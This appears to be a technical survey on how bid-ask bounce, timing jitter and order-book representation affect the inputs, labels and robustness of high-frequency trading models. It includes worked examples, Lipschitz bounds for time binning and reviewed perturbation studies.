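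The standard deviation of the output error also differs, at 1.4 bp for the plain sum and 15.4 bp for the alternating one. A test that added independent noise of the same variance to each return would give 11.0 bp for both models, greatly overstating the effect of bounce on a model that responds to trends and understating it for one that responds to reversals. The formula gᵀΣg gives the correct variance of the output error if the covariance matrix Σ has s²/2 on its diagonal and −s²/4 in the entries adjacent to it.

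### Features that amplify bounce

Bounce hardly affects the price itself. In the example, it shifts the price by 1 bp, while the efficient price typically moves 126 bp in a day. Taking the difference between successive prices removes most of the signal and doubles the noise variance, from 1 to 2 bp². The change from one return to the next, which some models use to measure acceleration, has a noise variance of 6 bp² and a signal variance of only 1.36 bp², so noise makes up 82% of its variance.

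Squaring returns prevents the errors from cancelling. Realised variance, a common estimate of volatility, is the sum of squared returns over a period. Each squared return contains s²/2 of noise on average, so the sum of n squared returns is too large by ns²/2 on average. Over one day in the example, the efficient price contributes 15,873 bp² and the noise in one-second returns adds 46,800 bp². A model would receive an annual volatility of 39.7% instead of 20%. With 78 five-minute returns, the noise adds only 156 bp², and the estimate is 20.1%.

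The effect of a single error on a squared return also depends on the size of the return. A 2 bp error changes the square of a zero return from 0 to 4, but changes the square of a 10 bp return from 100 to 144. The slope of the square increases without limit as the return grows, so this feature map has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

Dividing by an estimated volatility can amplify bounce much more. Suppose a feature is the last return divided by the standard deviation of the ten returns before it. If the quotes don't change and eleven trades in a row take place at the ask, all ten returns and the estimated volatility are zero. With random trade directions, this run has a probability of 1 in 2,048, and it is more likely if buys tend to follow buys.

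Programmers often set a minimum volatility to prevent division by zero. With a minimum of 0.1 bp, one trade at the bid after a run of unchanged prices gives a feature value of −20, compared with −1.2 when the standard deviation is at its usual 1.64 bp. Raising the minimum to 1 bp would limit the value to −2, but it would also make the feature less informative about small moves in quiet markets.

### A reversal that nobody can trade on

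Bounce adds error to the input, and in many datasets it also affects the label, the value a model learns to predict. If the feature is the last return and the label is the next one, both are calculated from the latest trade price, so a trade at the ask raises the feature and lowers the label.

Regressing the next return on the last gives a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the feature:

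−(s²/4) / (σ² + s²/2) = −1 / 2.68 ≈ −0.37,

where σ² is the variance of the efficient return. The regression explains about 14% of the variance of the next return, although the efficient price is completely unpredictable. Testing on later data would not expose the mistake, because the later prices bounce too.

Suppose the price has just fallen by 2 bp because a trade at the bid followed one at the ask. The regression predicts a rise of 0.75 bp. But a trader who buys with a market order pays the ask, which is 2 bp above the last price. If the quotes don't move, the trader loses 2 bp by selling at the bid.

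*Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows that, under Roll's model, a strategy that bets on reversals still earns the spread when its limit orders fill other traders' market orders. This income is payment for providing liquidity, but a simulation that assumes trades happen at the last recorded price would wrongly credit it to the forecast.

*Intraday Patterns in the Cross-section of Stock Returns* (2010) found such reversals in stock returns computed from trade prices, including at lags longer than one. Returns computed only from bids or only from asks showed no such reversals, and even some evidence of momentum. A constant spread with random trade directions produces no correlation beyond the first lag, so the reversals at longer lags require an additional factor, such as changes over time in the share of trades at the bid.

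Negative autocorrelation can have causes other than bounce. Portnaya (2026), in *The Bounce Has No Direction*, found an autocorrelation of −0.081 in the daily returns of SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. Bounce could produce this only if half the spread were about 28 bp, but the fund's effective spread is 1–3 bp. From trade to trade, bounce helps predict direction, because in Roll's model without news, a price that has just risen can only stay the same or fall. This contradicts Portnaya's claim that bounce predicts the size of the next move but never its direction.

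*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) uses bounce to test the whole process of developing a trading model. The test simulates an unpredictable efficient return, adds Roll-style bounce and runs the process on the result. If the process still reports lasting profits, it has probably mishandled the timing or prices of its trades. The suggested default gives returns an autocorrelation of −0.40, close to the value in our example. Adding random noise only to the inputs of a finished model would not reveal this error, because the false relationship comes from noise shared by the features and labels.

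### Attenuation of true relationships

Bounce also hides real relationships. Suppose the efficient price has some momentum, so that each efficient return predicts the next with a coefficient β of 0.10. If the label is free of noise but the feature is a one-second trade return, the regression slope is

β · σ² / (σ² + s²/2) = 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ 0.025.

The noise adds to the variance of the feature but not to its covariance with the label, so the coefficient shrinks by a factor of one minus the noise share, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the label also contains the latest trade price, the slope becomes 0.025 − 0.37 ≈ −0.35, and the momentum looks like a strong reversal. In a model with several features, another feature that correlates with the efficient return can receive some of the lost weight even if it has no effect of its own.

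The smaller coefficient predicts best as long as the live feature is as noisy as the training data. A model with a coefficient of 0.10 would respond too strongly to returns that are mostly bounce. If the spread later halved to 1 bp, the best coefficient would rise to 0.058, and a model fitted to the older data would respond too weakly. The low sensitivity here comes from noisy training data, so it is not evidence that the true relationship is weak.

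### How large is the noise in real markets?

In *High Frequency Market Microstructure Noise Estimates and Liquidity Measures*, Aït-Sahalia and Yu (2009) estimated noise in the trade prices of New York Stock Exchange common stocks from June 1995 to December 2005, including every stock on each day it traded at least 200 times. Their statistical model can separate the variance of the efficient price from that of the noise because noise makes consecutive returns negatively correlated.

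The average standard deviation of the noise was 5 bp. In Roll's model the error in a price is half the spread, so this corresponds to a spread of 10 bp, five times the spread in our example. The average annual volatility was 34.8%, and noise made up, on average, 36.6% of the variance of returns. These stocks traded about 910 times a day, or once every 26 seconds. The efficient price typically moves more in 26 seconds than in one, so the noise share is lower than it would be for one-second returns with the same spread.

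The quoted spread alone accounted for 63% of the variation in noise across stocks and days, so bounce was probably the main source but not the only one. Aït-Sahalia and Yu list others, including the rounding of prices to whole ticks and the gradual response of prices to large trades. *When Frictions are Fractional* (2021) argues that trading costs can also add noise that changes continuously, not just from trade to trade. Aït-Sahalia and Yu point out that researchers cannot separate this kind of noise from the efficient price in the data without further assumptions.

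Spreads and noise have since fallen for heavily traded stocks. Ødegaard (2023), in *Trading costs*, applied Roll's formula to individual trades in the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro and estimated a spread of 26 bp in September 1997 and 1.8 bp on one day in December 2012. Aït-Sahalia and Xiu (2019), in *A Hausman test for the presence of market microstructure noise*, compared ordinary realised variance with an estimate that is robust to noise. For the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, their test on five-second returns detected noise in 80% of stock-weeks in 2003 and 34% in 2012. On five-minute returns, it detected noise in 17% and 7%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But for the 30 least liquid stocks in the S&P 500, the test detected noise in 30% of stock-weeks in 2012.

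The noise also differs between stocks in more than its size. *Asset-specific limit order microstructure noise* (Bibinger, Grüber and Jirak, 2026) found in recent Nasdaq data that the shape of the noise distribution in quotes varies by stock and affects estimates of the efficient price and its volatility. A spread of 2 bp is realistic for a very liquid stock or fund, but a robustness test should estimate the noise separately for each stock and period.

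### Removing the noise

Using mid-prices removes bounce completely in Roll's model, because the average of the bid and the ask is the efficient price. Real mid-prices are noisier. Andersen, Cebiroglu and Hautsch (2017), in *Volatility, Information Feedback and Market Microstructure Noise*, computed autocorrelations of one- and two-second mid-price returns for large Nasdaq stocks in ten-minute blocks. The values fell outside the 95% confidence band about four times as often as expected by chance, and positive values were roughly as common as negative ones. Independent noise can produce only negative autocorrelation, so the paper proposes a model in which prices adjust to news with a delay. *Optimal Trading of Microstructure Mean Reversion* (2026) describes another source of error, in which a burst of orders pushes the mid-price away from the efficient price and part of the move reverses as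 new orders refill the book.

Ardia and colleagues also describe a weighted midpoint, which moves towards the ask when more shares are waiting at the bid than at the ask. It equals the mid-price plus half the spread times the order imbalance. In our example, an imbalance that swings from −0.9 to 0.9 moves the weighted midpoint by 1.8 bp, almost as much as a full bounce. The imbalance may help predict the next price, but it also makes the price feature sensitive to small orders when the queues are short.

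Longer intervals leave the bounce in each return unchanged and increase the signal.

| Interval | Volatility of efficient price | Noise share of variance | Slope from bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.82 bp | 75% | −0.37 |
| 10 seconds | 2.6 bp | 23% | −0.11 |
| 1 minute | 6.4 bp | 4.7% | −0.023 |
| 5 minutes | 14.3 bp | 1.0% | −0.005 |

This loses detail about the latest moves, which a model of the next few seconds may need. A volatility feature can still use the detailed data. Aït-Sahalia and Yu describe an estimator that averages realised variance over many overlapping five-minute grids, which gives 16,029 bp² in our example. The estimator then subtracts 78/23,400 of the sum of squared one-second returns. That sum is 62,673 bp², so this removes 209 bp² and leaves 15,820 bp². A small correction for the number of returns brings the result to the true value of 15,873 bp².

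Pre-averaging averages several consecutive prices before computing returns. *Realised quantile-based estimation of the integrated variance* (2026) uses it to make a volatility estimate robust to noise. Averaging k trade prices at a time reduces the noise variance of the difference between neighbouring averages from s²/2 to s²/(2k). With blocks of ten one-second prices, noise is 4% of the variance, compared with 23% for ordinary ten-second returns.

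This calculation assumes that the errors are independent of each other and of the efficient price. *Pre-averaging estimators of the ex-post covariance matrix in noisy diffusion models* (2026) makes the same assumption but notes that it is questionable at very high frequencies. If buys follow buys, several trades in a block have the same error and averaging removes less of it.

Averaging also delays the feature, since the last ten prices are on average 4.5 seconds old. And it can create a false correlation between successive changes, because a price move late in one block affects both the change into that block and the change out of it. In our example, successive changes in the ten-second averages have a correlation of about +0.21, although the efficient price has no momentum. A model trained to predict the next average would learn a trend that no one can trade on. To avoid this, the label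 should be a change in the unaveraged mid-price that starts after the last price in the feature.

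## How does timing jitter become an input perturbation?

Bid-ask bounce puts an error in a price. A price can also be right but carry the wrong time, and this matters because most market features depend on when things happened. Suppose event i happens at time tᵢ and the data give its time as

tᵢ + c + δᵢ,

where c is the same for every event and δᵢ varies from one event to the next. The variable part is the timing jitter. It can shift a feature's value slightly, or it can change the order of events, which may alter a feature a great deal however small the jitter is.

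### Sources of timing error

Clocks at different exchanges disagree slightly. Bartlett and McCrary (2016), in *How Rigged Are Stock Markets?*, report that US exchanges have had to synchronise their clocks to within 100 microseconds since 2015. *OpenMarket* (2026), a dataset that pairs the crypto exchange Binance with the prediction market Polymarket, estimates clock error from the shortest delay each day between each venue's timestamp and the time of receipt. These minimum delays stay flat, which limits the drift between the two clocks to 6 ms, but this check cannot detect a constant offset. The median lag between a Binance trade and the matching Polymarket update is only 16 ms, so a clock error of a few milliseconds matters.

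Distance adds a nearly constant delay. Light takes 188 µs to travel the 35 miles between the New Jersey data centres of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. Borrill (2026) estimates in *Engineered Simultaneity* that a signal takes 5.9 ms to travel through optical fibre from New Jersey to the futures exchange near Chicago, 1,180 km away.

Queues add a variable delay. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of market data for a stock-index future at the Chicago exchange operator CME. The exchange's matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers, often processes consecutive transactions a fraction of a microsecond apart. The software that publishes them sends at most one packet every 7.5 µs, so its delay grows about tenfold in bursts. If 20 transactions happen almost at once and each needs its own packet, the last packet leaves about 140 µs after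 the first.

Recording software can add far more. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) compared exchange times with collection times in 547 Polymarket markets. In a typical market, the median delay was 41.5 ms, but one delay in ten exceeded 166 ms and one in a hundred exceeded 6.1 seconds.

Rounding also adds jitter. A clock that records whole milliseconds, like those on Bitfinex and Bitstamp, can be off by up to 1 ms. Without a sequence number, the data don't show the order of events within the same millisecond.

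*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) divides a trader's reaction to the market into four delays: publication by the exchange, the network trip to the trader, the decision, and the trip back. The first two make a model's input out of date, and the last two let the market move before the order arrives. The paper also reports that trades made in immediate reaction to an earlier event tend to occur when the order imbalance is extreme. Queues also lengthen during such bursts, so delays and market conditions are related. A test that adds independent random jitter to every timestamp would miss this relationship.

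### Constant and variable delay

If every price arrives 20 ms late, a one-second return is still correct for the second that ended 20 ms ago. The time between events doesn't change, and a model trained on data with the same delay has already adapted to it. But if the delay grows from 20 ms at the start of the window to 50 ms at the end, the return covers only 0.97 seconds.

The efficient price of the hypothetical stock from the previous section typically moves 0.82 bp in a second, and the typical move grows with the square root of time. A price that is δ seconds old is therefore off by about 0.82√δ bp. This is 0.026 bp for a delay of 1 ms and 0.12 bp for 20 ms, while bounce shifts each trade price by 1 bp.

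The error is small, but it shrinks more slowly than the delay. The price moves at 0.82 bp per second over a full second and 26 bp per second over a millisecond. This rate grows without limit as the interval shrinks, so the map from sampling time to price has no finite Lipschitz constant in this price model. The error is also much larger in bursts. If volatility and delay both rise tenfold, the typical error rises about 32-fold (10 × √10).

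### When the order of events changes

Trade data often don't show whether the buyer or the seller started the trade. The usual remedy is the Lee–Ready algorithm, which labels a trade above the mid-price at the time as a purchase and one below it as a sale. If the trade price equals the mid-price, the algorithm uses the direction of the last price change.

Suppose the bid is $100.00 and the ask $100.02. A buyer takes all the shares on offer at $100.02, and the quotes then rise to $100.03 and $100.05. The trade was above the old mid-price of $100.01, so it was a purchase. If the new quotes appear in the data before the trade, the algorithm compares $100.02 with a mid-price of $100.04 and labels the trade a sale, which changes the feature from +1 to −1. A timing error of one microsecond is enough to cause this if the two events are close together.

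Public US data make such reversals likely. The exchanges send their quotes and trades to two central processors, which merge them into a consolidated feed. Bartlett and McCrary measured the delay for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index during the first eleven months of microsecond reporting. On average, processing finished 1.13 ms after the event for quotes and 22.84 ms after it for trades. Nearly a third of the trades took place off-exchange. Without them, the average for trades was below 1 ms, which implies an average of around 70 ms for the off-exchange trades. Sorting events by processing time will therefore place many of these trades after quotes that actually followed them.

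The effect on prices was small. At about 97% of trades, the best quotes in the consolidated feed matched the delay-free quotes that Bartlett and McCrary reconstructed. The other 3% of trades came just after a quote had changed, and these are the moments that a model of very short-term price moves is meant to capture.

The processors have since become faster. In 2014–16, messages about stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange and regional exchanges spent an average of 410 µs (trades) or 450 µs (quotes) inside the processor. By July 2026, the averages were 20.9 µs and 19.9 µs, according to CTA Plan's *Key Operating Metrics of Tape A&B U.S. Equities Securities Information Processor* (2026). These figures exclude the trip from the exchange and the late reporting of off-exchange trades, so they are not comparable with the 1.13 ms and 22.84 ms figures. CTA Plan's *Latency Charts* cover the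 whole interval from the exchange's matching engine to the processor's exit.

Borrill points out that the official best quote depends on the order in which messages reach the processor, so a processor in another place would sometimes report a different quote. Borrill also argues that, because of relativity, events at distant exchanges have no true order. This has no practical importance here because the exchanges do not move relative to each other, and even an observer on an airliner flying at 250 metres per second would measure a difference of only about 3 nanoseconds in the time between events in New Jersey and Illinois.

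Correcting for delay improves the labels. *In the Blink of an Eye* (Holden, Pierson and Wu, 2023) matched more than 650 million US trades with exchanges' own records of order executions. Allowing for the delay between exchange and processor raised the accuracy of Lee–Ready from 86% to 92%. A more demanding method, which works out the best quotes as seen from each exchange, added another 0.58 percentage points.

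Labeling errors shrink any feature that averages trade directions. If a share p of the labels is wrong, equally often for purchases and sales, the average recorded direction is 1 − 2p times the true one. This factor is 0.72 at 86% accuracy and 0.84 at 92%, so a model trained on uncorrected data and then run on corrected data would receive values about 17% larger than those it was trained on.

Carrion and Kolay (2020), in *Trade signing in fast markets*, found that Lee–Ready works at least as well in very fast markets as it did in slower ones. This is compatible with the gain that Holden and colleagues measured, because an algorithm can match its past accuracy and still improve with better timing. The potential gain is larger when timestamps are coarse. Jurkatis (2020), in *Inferring trade directions in fast markets*, proposed a method that searches for the quote that matches each trade, which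 halved the error rate on data with times in whole seconds.

Tied timestamps can reverse a conclusion. Dubach (2026), in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, checked trade directions on Polymarket against blockchain records. The volume-weighted average price move in the five minutes after a trade was 0.689 cents in the direction of the trade. With directions inferred only from price changes, the same average was −0.374 cents. The reversal disappeared when Dubach excluded tied trades.

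### Fixed time bins

Many feature maps add up events in fixed time bins, such as the shares traded in each tenth of a second. Chowdhury, Sharmin and Ahmed analyse such features in *On The Robustness-Resolution Tradeoff In Temporal Quantization Of Event Streams*. An encoder ψ(t) takes the time of one event and returns a list with the fraction of the event in each bin. The feature map multiplies each list by its event's size and adds up the results.

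Hard binning puts the whole event in the bin that contains its timestamp t. The encoding is therefore a step function of t and has no finite Lipschitz constant. An arbitrarily small shift can move an event across a bin boundary, which changes the encoding from (1, 0) to (0, 1), an l1 distance of 2.

However, most events are not close to a boundary. If no timestamp is off by more than ε, and ε is less than half the bin width Δ, only events within ε of a boundary can change bins. Moving one event changes the features by at most twice its size, so the total change is at most twice the combined size of these events.

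A finite Lipschitz constant requires a continuous encoder. Chowdhury and colleagues consider continuous encoders that meet two conditions:

- They preserve event mass, which means that the shares are never negative and always add up to 1.
- They are exact at anchors spaced Δ apart, which means that an event at time kΔ goes entirely into bin k.

Every such encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/Δ when output changes are measured in the l1 norm. Two neighbouring anchors are Δ apart in time, and their encodings are 2 apart because the encoder puts them entirely in different bins, so the ratio of output change to input change is 2/Δ.

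Linear interpolation attains this minimum. It divides an event between the two nearest anchors in proportion to closeness:

share in bin k = 1 − α, share in bin k + 1 = α, where α = (t − kΔ)/Δ.

With anchors every 10 ms, an event at 13 ms has a share of 0.7 at the 10 ms anchor and 0.3 at the 20 ms anchor. Moving the event by h between two anchors spaced Δ apart shifts h/Δ from one bin to the other, a total change of 2h/Δ. For a longer move, the changes between successive anchors add up to at most 2/Δ times the distance. Linear interpolation is also the only encoder that uses just the two nearest bins, preserves mass and keeps the average time of each event correct.

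An encoder can have a smaller constant only if it violates one of the conditions. For example, an encoder that spreads every event evenly over all bins has a constant of zero, but its output contains no information about when events occurred.

For a whole stream of events, the changes add up to at most 2/Δ times the sum of each event's size multiplied by its timing error. Dividing by the total size of the events gives the drift, which is at most 2ε/Δ. To keep the drift at or below a tolerance τ, it is enough to choose

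Δ ≥ 2ε/τ.

With timing errors of up to 0.5 ms and a tolerance of 0.1, the bins should be at least 10 ms wide. The rule does not determine which width gives the best predictions. The drift bound and a Lipschitz bound on the classifier can together also rule out a change of class.

The advantage of linear interpolation is less clear for average errors. Suppose events fall evenly across the bins and the errors are uniform between −ε and ε. With hard binning, an event changes bins with probability ε/(2Δ), and each switch produces a change of 2, so the mean change is ε/Δ. Linear interpolation makes a small change to nearly every event, and the mean is again about ε/Δ. Any large difference in average drift must come from how events combine. Many small changes in the same bin partly cancel, which happens less often when a few whole events jump between bins.

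### Tests on speech and vision data

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the two encoders on three datasets. SHD contains spoken digits, converted into pulses in 700 frequency channels. N-MNIST contains handwritten digits and DVS128 Gesture contains hand and arm movements, both recorded by a camera that reports changes in brightness. Small neural networks classified the recordings, with three training runs for each setting. The table gives the results for timestamp errors of up to a tenth of the bin width.

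| Dataset | Bin width | Accuracy without jitter, hard / linear | Drift, hard / linear | Flip rate, hard / linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHD | 10 ms | 83.6% / 85.2% | 0.084 / 0.037 | 3.42% / 0.88% |
| N-MNIST | 30 ms | 99.4% / 99.3% | 0.078 / 0.033 | 0.133% / 0.037% |
| DVS128 Gesture | 100 ms | 95.5% / 95.2% | 0.056 / 0.021 | 0.505% / 0% |

Linear interpolation reduced the drift by 47–72% across jitter sizes from 2.5% to 20% of the bin width. The drop in flips is most convincing for speech, where they fell from about 230 to 60 in 6,792 predictions. For gestures, they fell from four to zero in only 792 predictions. Shifting the hard bins didn't help. The best of 64 starting points reduced the amount of data near a boundary by only 0.74%.

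In another test on SHD, the jitter stayed at 0.5 ms while the bin width varied from 2.5 to 40 ms. A straight line in 1/Δ fitted the drift with an R² of 0.992, but the drift was not strictly proportional to 1/Δ. It fell by a factor of 44 when the width increased by a factor of 16, probably because more events share a wide bin and cancel. The largest drift in any test was less than a third of the bound 2ε/Δ, so the design rule gives wider bins than necessary for these data.

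### An illustration with trades

None of these recordings comes from a market. The proofs apply to any feature that adds up events, including traded volume, but the numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a model receives trading volume in 100 ms bins, and timing jitter shifts the recorded time of a 200-share trade from 99.9 ms to 100.1 ms. With hard bins, all 200 shares move from one bin to the next, an l1 change of 400 shares. With linear interpolation, the change is 0.4 shares.

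The design rule requires wide bins for feeds with occasional long delays. Covering 99% of the delays in the Polymarket archive described above would require an ε of 6.1 seconds, and a tolerance of 0.1 would then require bins about two minutes wide. But because the proof adds up individual errors, we can replace ε with the average absolute error, weighted by trade size. If this average is 20 ms after subtracting the constant part of the delay, bins of 400 ms are enough.

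Linear interpolation also gives a forecasting model trained on completed bins access to future data, unless the feature map adds a one-bin delay. The bin anchored at 10:00:00.0 includes part of every trade until 10:00:00.1, so its value isn't final until then. The theorem doesn't cover features such as the last price in each bin, because they select one event instead of summing over events.

### The Epps effect

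Timing also affects features that combine two stocks. In 1979, Thomas Epps found that the measured correlation between stock returns falls as the return interval gets shorter. *Anomaly detection in European cryptocurrency exchange-traded products* (2026) reports the same pattern in four exchange-traded crypto products, whose correlations were between 0.174 and 0.435 for one-minute returns and between 0.745 and 0.982 for daily returns.

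One cause of timing jitter is that stocks trade at different moments. Suppose the efficient prices of stocks A and B have a correlation of 0.8 over any interval. We compute their returns from 10:00:00 to 10:01:00 using the last trade before each time. Stock A last traded 5 seconds before the start and 20 seconds before the end, so its return covers −5 to 40 seconds, measured from 10:00:00. Stock B last traded 15 seconds before the start and 10 seconds before the end, so its return covers −15 to 50 seconds. The two returns overlap for 45 seconds.

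Münnix, Schäfer and Guhr (2010), in *Statistical causes for the Epps effect in microstructure noise*, show that each pair of returns contributes the true correlation multiplied by the fraction of the interval in which the two returns overlap. Here the contribution is 0.8 × 45/60 = 0.60. The same gaps reduce the contribution more when the interval is shorter.

| Return interval | Overlap | Contribution to correlation |
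|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 0.40 |
| 1 minute | 45 seconds | 0.60 |
| 5 minutes | 285 seconds | 0.76 |

If both stocks trade at random times with the same average rate λ, there is a formula for the average. A common price change enters each stock's data at its next trade. The time d between these two trades has an exponential distribution with rate λ. A return interval of length Δ that contains one of the trades also contains the other with probability 1 − d/Δ, or never if d exceeds Δ. Averaging over d gives

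measured correlation = true correlation × [1 − (1 − e^(−λΔ)) / (λΔ)].

With one trade every 10 seconds on average and a true correlation of 0.8, the measured correlation is 0.04 for one-second returns, 0.29 for ten-second returns, 0.67 for one-minute returns and 0.77 for five-minute returns. Noise from the bid-ask spread lowers these correlations further.

There are competing explanations. *Correlation emergence in two coupled simulated limit order books* (2024) lists three apparent sources: trading at different times, one stock systematically leading another, and the tick size (the smallest allowed price change). In *The Epps effect revisited* (2008), Tóth and Kertész give another, the time people need to react to news.

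Tóth and Kertész studied New York Stock Exchange trades between 1993 and 2003, when trading became five to ten times more frequent. If different trading times were the main cause, the effect should have faded at much shorter intervals by 2003. For each of three pairs of stocks, they measured the interval at which the correlation reached 63% of its long-run value. For Coca-Cola and Pepsi, it was 920 seconds in 1993 and 800 seconds in 2003, and no pair showed a clear trend.

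The formula above reaches 63% at about 2.5 times the average wait between trades. The New York stocks that Aït-Sahalia and Yu studied over a similar period traded every 26 seconds on average, so the formula would reach 63% at about 65 seconds. The measured intervals ranged from 420 to 1,320 seconds, so something slower must have contributed. Tóth and Kertész suggest that traders' reactions to the same news spread over several minutes.

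Münnix and colleagues found a larger role for trading times in 2007. They corrected the correlations of closely related S&P 500 stocks by dividing each product of returns by its overlap share. After this correction, the correlations of ten-minute returns were less than 3% below their long-run level. For stocks priced between $10 and $20, trading times and tick size together explained up to 75% of the effect. The correction was unreliable below three minutes, where lags between stocks may dominate, so it cannot be used to establish the cause at the intervals that fast trading models use.

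*A Gabor-Epps uncertainty principle for traders* (Gebbie, 2026) combines the two explanations by multiplying the formula by a second factor of the same form, with λ replaced by the rate at which the two prices respond to each other. If this rate is one per minute, the one-minute correlation in the example falls from 0.67 to 0.25. Because the two factors have the same form, we cannot tell from a single pair's curve whether infrequent trading or slow response is lowering the correlation. Comparing years with different trading rates, as Tóth and Kertész did, can separate the two effects.

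The missing correlation appears in a model's data as a false lead of one stock over the other. In the two-stock example, B's last price is 10 seconds newer than A's, so B's return includes 10 seconds of shared movement that A's data will show only after A's next trade. B's return therefore has a correlation of about 0.8 × 10/60 = 0.13 with A's next return. A trader can rarely profit from this, because A's quotes will usually have moved before A trades again. Computing both returns from quotes removes much of the error if quotes change more often than trades occur. A model that must use trade prices can also take the age of each price as a feature.

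## What have perturbation tests on trading models found?

Published perturbation tests on trading models rarely use bid-ask bounce or timing jitter. Most add small orders to the limit order book, and a few change other inputs, such as sentiment scores. These tests are still relevant to measurement error because they measure how much a model's output moves when market data changes slightly. The tests from before 2025 provide early findings on older kinds of network.

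### Orders added to the book

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021), an early study, used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. It reduced each snapshot of the book to one number, the average of the ten best bid and ten best ask prices, weighted by the shares waiting at each. A model received one minute of these averages (6,000 numbers) and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

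The researchers compared a linear model, a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input step by step. They perturbed the input by adding orders in whole shares at prices already among the ten best. They used a gradient-based search to look for orders that would make the model's output wrong while requiring at most $100,000 of capital. For comparison, they added random orders using more than $2 million.

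| Stock and model | Accuracy, no extra orders | Random orders | Searched orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% |
| Ford, feed-forward | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% |
| Nvidia, feed-forward | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% |

The results for General Electric resembled those for Ford. The orders found by search that made the linear and feed-forward models predict wrongly on Ford added only about 0.4% to the shares on the order book.

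Goldblum and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the models are robust to random noise, because guessing is right a third of the time and no model beat it by more than four percentage points. On Ford stock, random orders lowered the feed-forward network's accuracy by 3.4 points, which was its entire advantage over guessing. However, the random orders were very large, so ordinary market noise may do less harm.

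The feed-forward network was less robust than the linear model on all three stocks. The LSTM ranked as the most robust, probably because the gradient-based search missed perturbations that would have changed its predictions. Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are of little use for finding such perturbations. They also computed one fixed pattern of orders on a feed-forward network and applied it to all three models for Ford. It produced the intended wrong prediction in 40% of eligible cases for the LSTM, 36% for the feed-forward network and 12% for the linear model.

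Models for Nvidia stock were hard to attack for a different reason. Nvidia shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded, so an attacker could change the average price only in coarse steps, even by adding one share at a time. These limits on possible orders protected the models, which may still have large Lipschitz constants.

The search also used information that no trader has in advance, namely the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of data. Other traders didn't react, because the simulation replayed historical data. The accuracies under searched orders are therefore a worst case that live data are unlikely to produce.

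*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) measures the response to a single hypothetical order on cryptocurrency exchanges. It finds that the predicted price move depends on both the order's size and its distance from the best price. It concludes that systems for detecting spoofing, the illegal posting of orders to fake supply or demand, need to take distance into account. Measuring output change per order also avoids having to choose a norm for the input change.

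### One share that shifts every level

Many models receive the order book as a list of levels. Level 1 gives the best price and the number of shares waiting there, level 2 gives the same for the next price with any orders, and so on. The list skips empty prices, so a new order at an empty price moves all later levels down by one.

Suppose the four lowest asks are as shown below, and someone offers one share at $10.03.

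| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 shares at $10.02 | 50 shares at $10.02 |
| 2 | 80 shares at $10.04 | 1 share at $10.03 |
| 3 | 20 shares at $10.05 | 80 shares at $10.04 |
| 4 | 60 shares at $10.07 | 20 shares at $10.05 |

The three later share counts change by 79, 60 and 40, so the input changes by 179 in the l1 norm and 107 in the l2 norm. The 60 shares at $10.07 are also no longer in the input. If the input instead had one entry for every possible price, only the entry for $10.03 would change, from 0 to 1, so the perturbation would have size 1 in every norm.

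The level-based feature map has a jump here. On exchanges that allow fractional orders, an order for a thousandth of a unit would shift the features by almost as much, so the map has no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to order size. Even if the network had a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the l1 norm, one share could change its score by 179.

Researchers at J.P. Morgan examined this problem in two early studies. In an example from *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021), ten one-share orders change a list of 40 numbers by 344.6 in the l2 norm. If the list instead had one entry per price, the change would be about 3.2.

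Both studies used FI-2010, a public dataset covering five Helsinki stocks over ten trading days. The models received the last ten snapshots and predicted whether the average mid-price over a coming period would be higher, lower or about the same. The researchers trained the models on ordinary data, then filled empty price levels in the test data with minimum-size orders. They added orders only beyond the best bid and ask, so the mid-price and the correct answers did not change.

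The follow-up study, *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021), compared the level-based list with two alternatives. Each has 41 entries, one for every price within 20 ticks of the mid-price. The entries are the volume at each price in one alternative and the cumulative volume from the best quote out to each price in the other. The table gives accuracy before and after the researchers added orders on both sides of the book.

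| Model | Levels | Volume at each price | Cumulative volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53.0% → 49.4% | 59.6% → 59.6% | 54.2% → 54.2% |
| Feed-forward | 60.1% → 50.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| LSTM | 70.7% → 57.8% | 75.2% → 75.2% | 77.5% → 77.5% |
| DeepLOB | 77.3% → 51.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Temporal convolutional network | not tested | 77.8% → 77.8% | 78.8% → 78.8% |

DeepLOB, a convolutional and recurrent network designed for level-based input, was the most accurate model on that input before the change and lost the most accuracy after it. In the earlier study, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 47.5%. After the change, it assigned almost every test case to the "stationary" class, which was correct for about 47% of them, so its forecasts were effectively useless.

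The new inputs improved both accuracy and robustness, with no trade-off between them. But the test favours these inputs, because one extra share barely changes a list of volumes by price. Both lists are centred on the mid-price, so when it moves, the volumes shift to different entries. Neither study tested the effect of such a shift, because the added orders never changed the mid-price.

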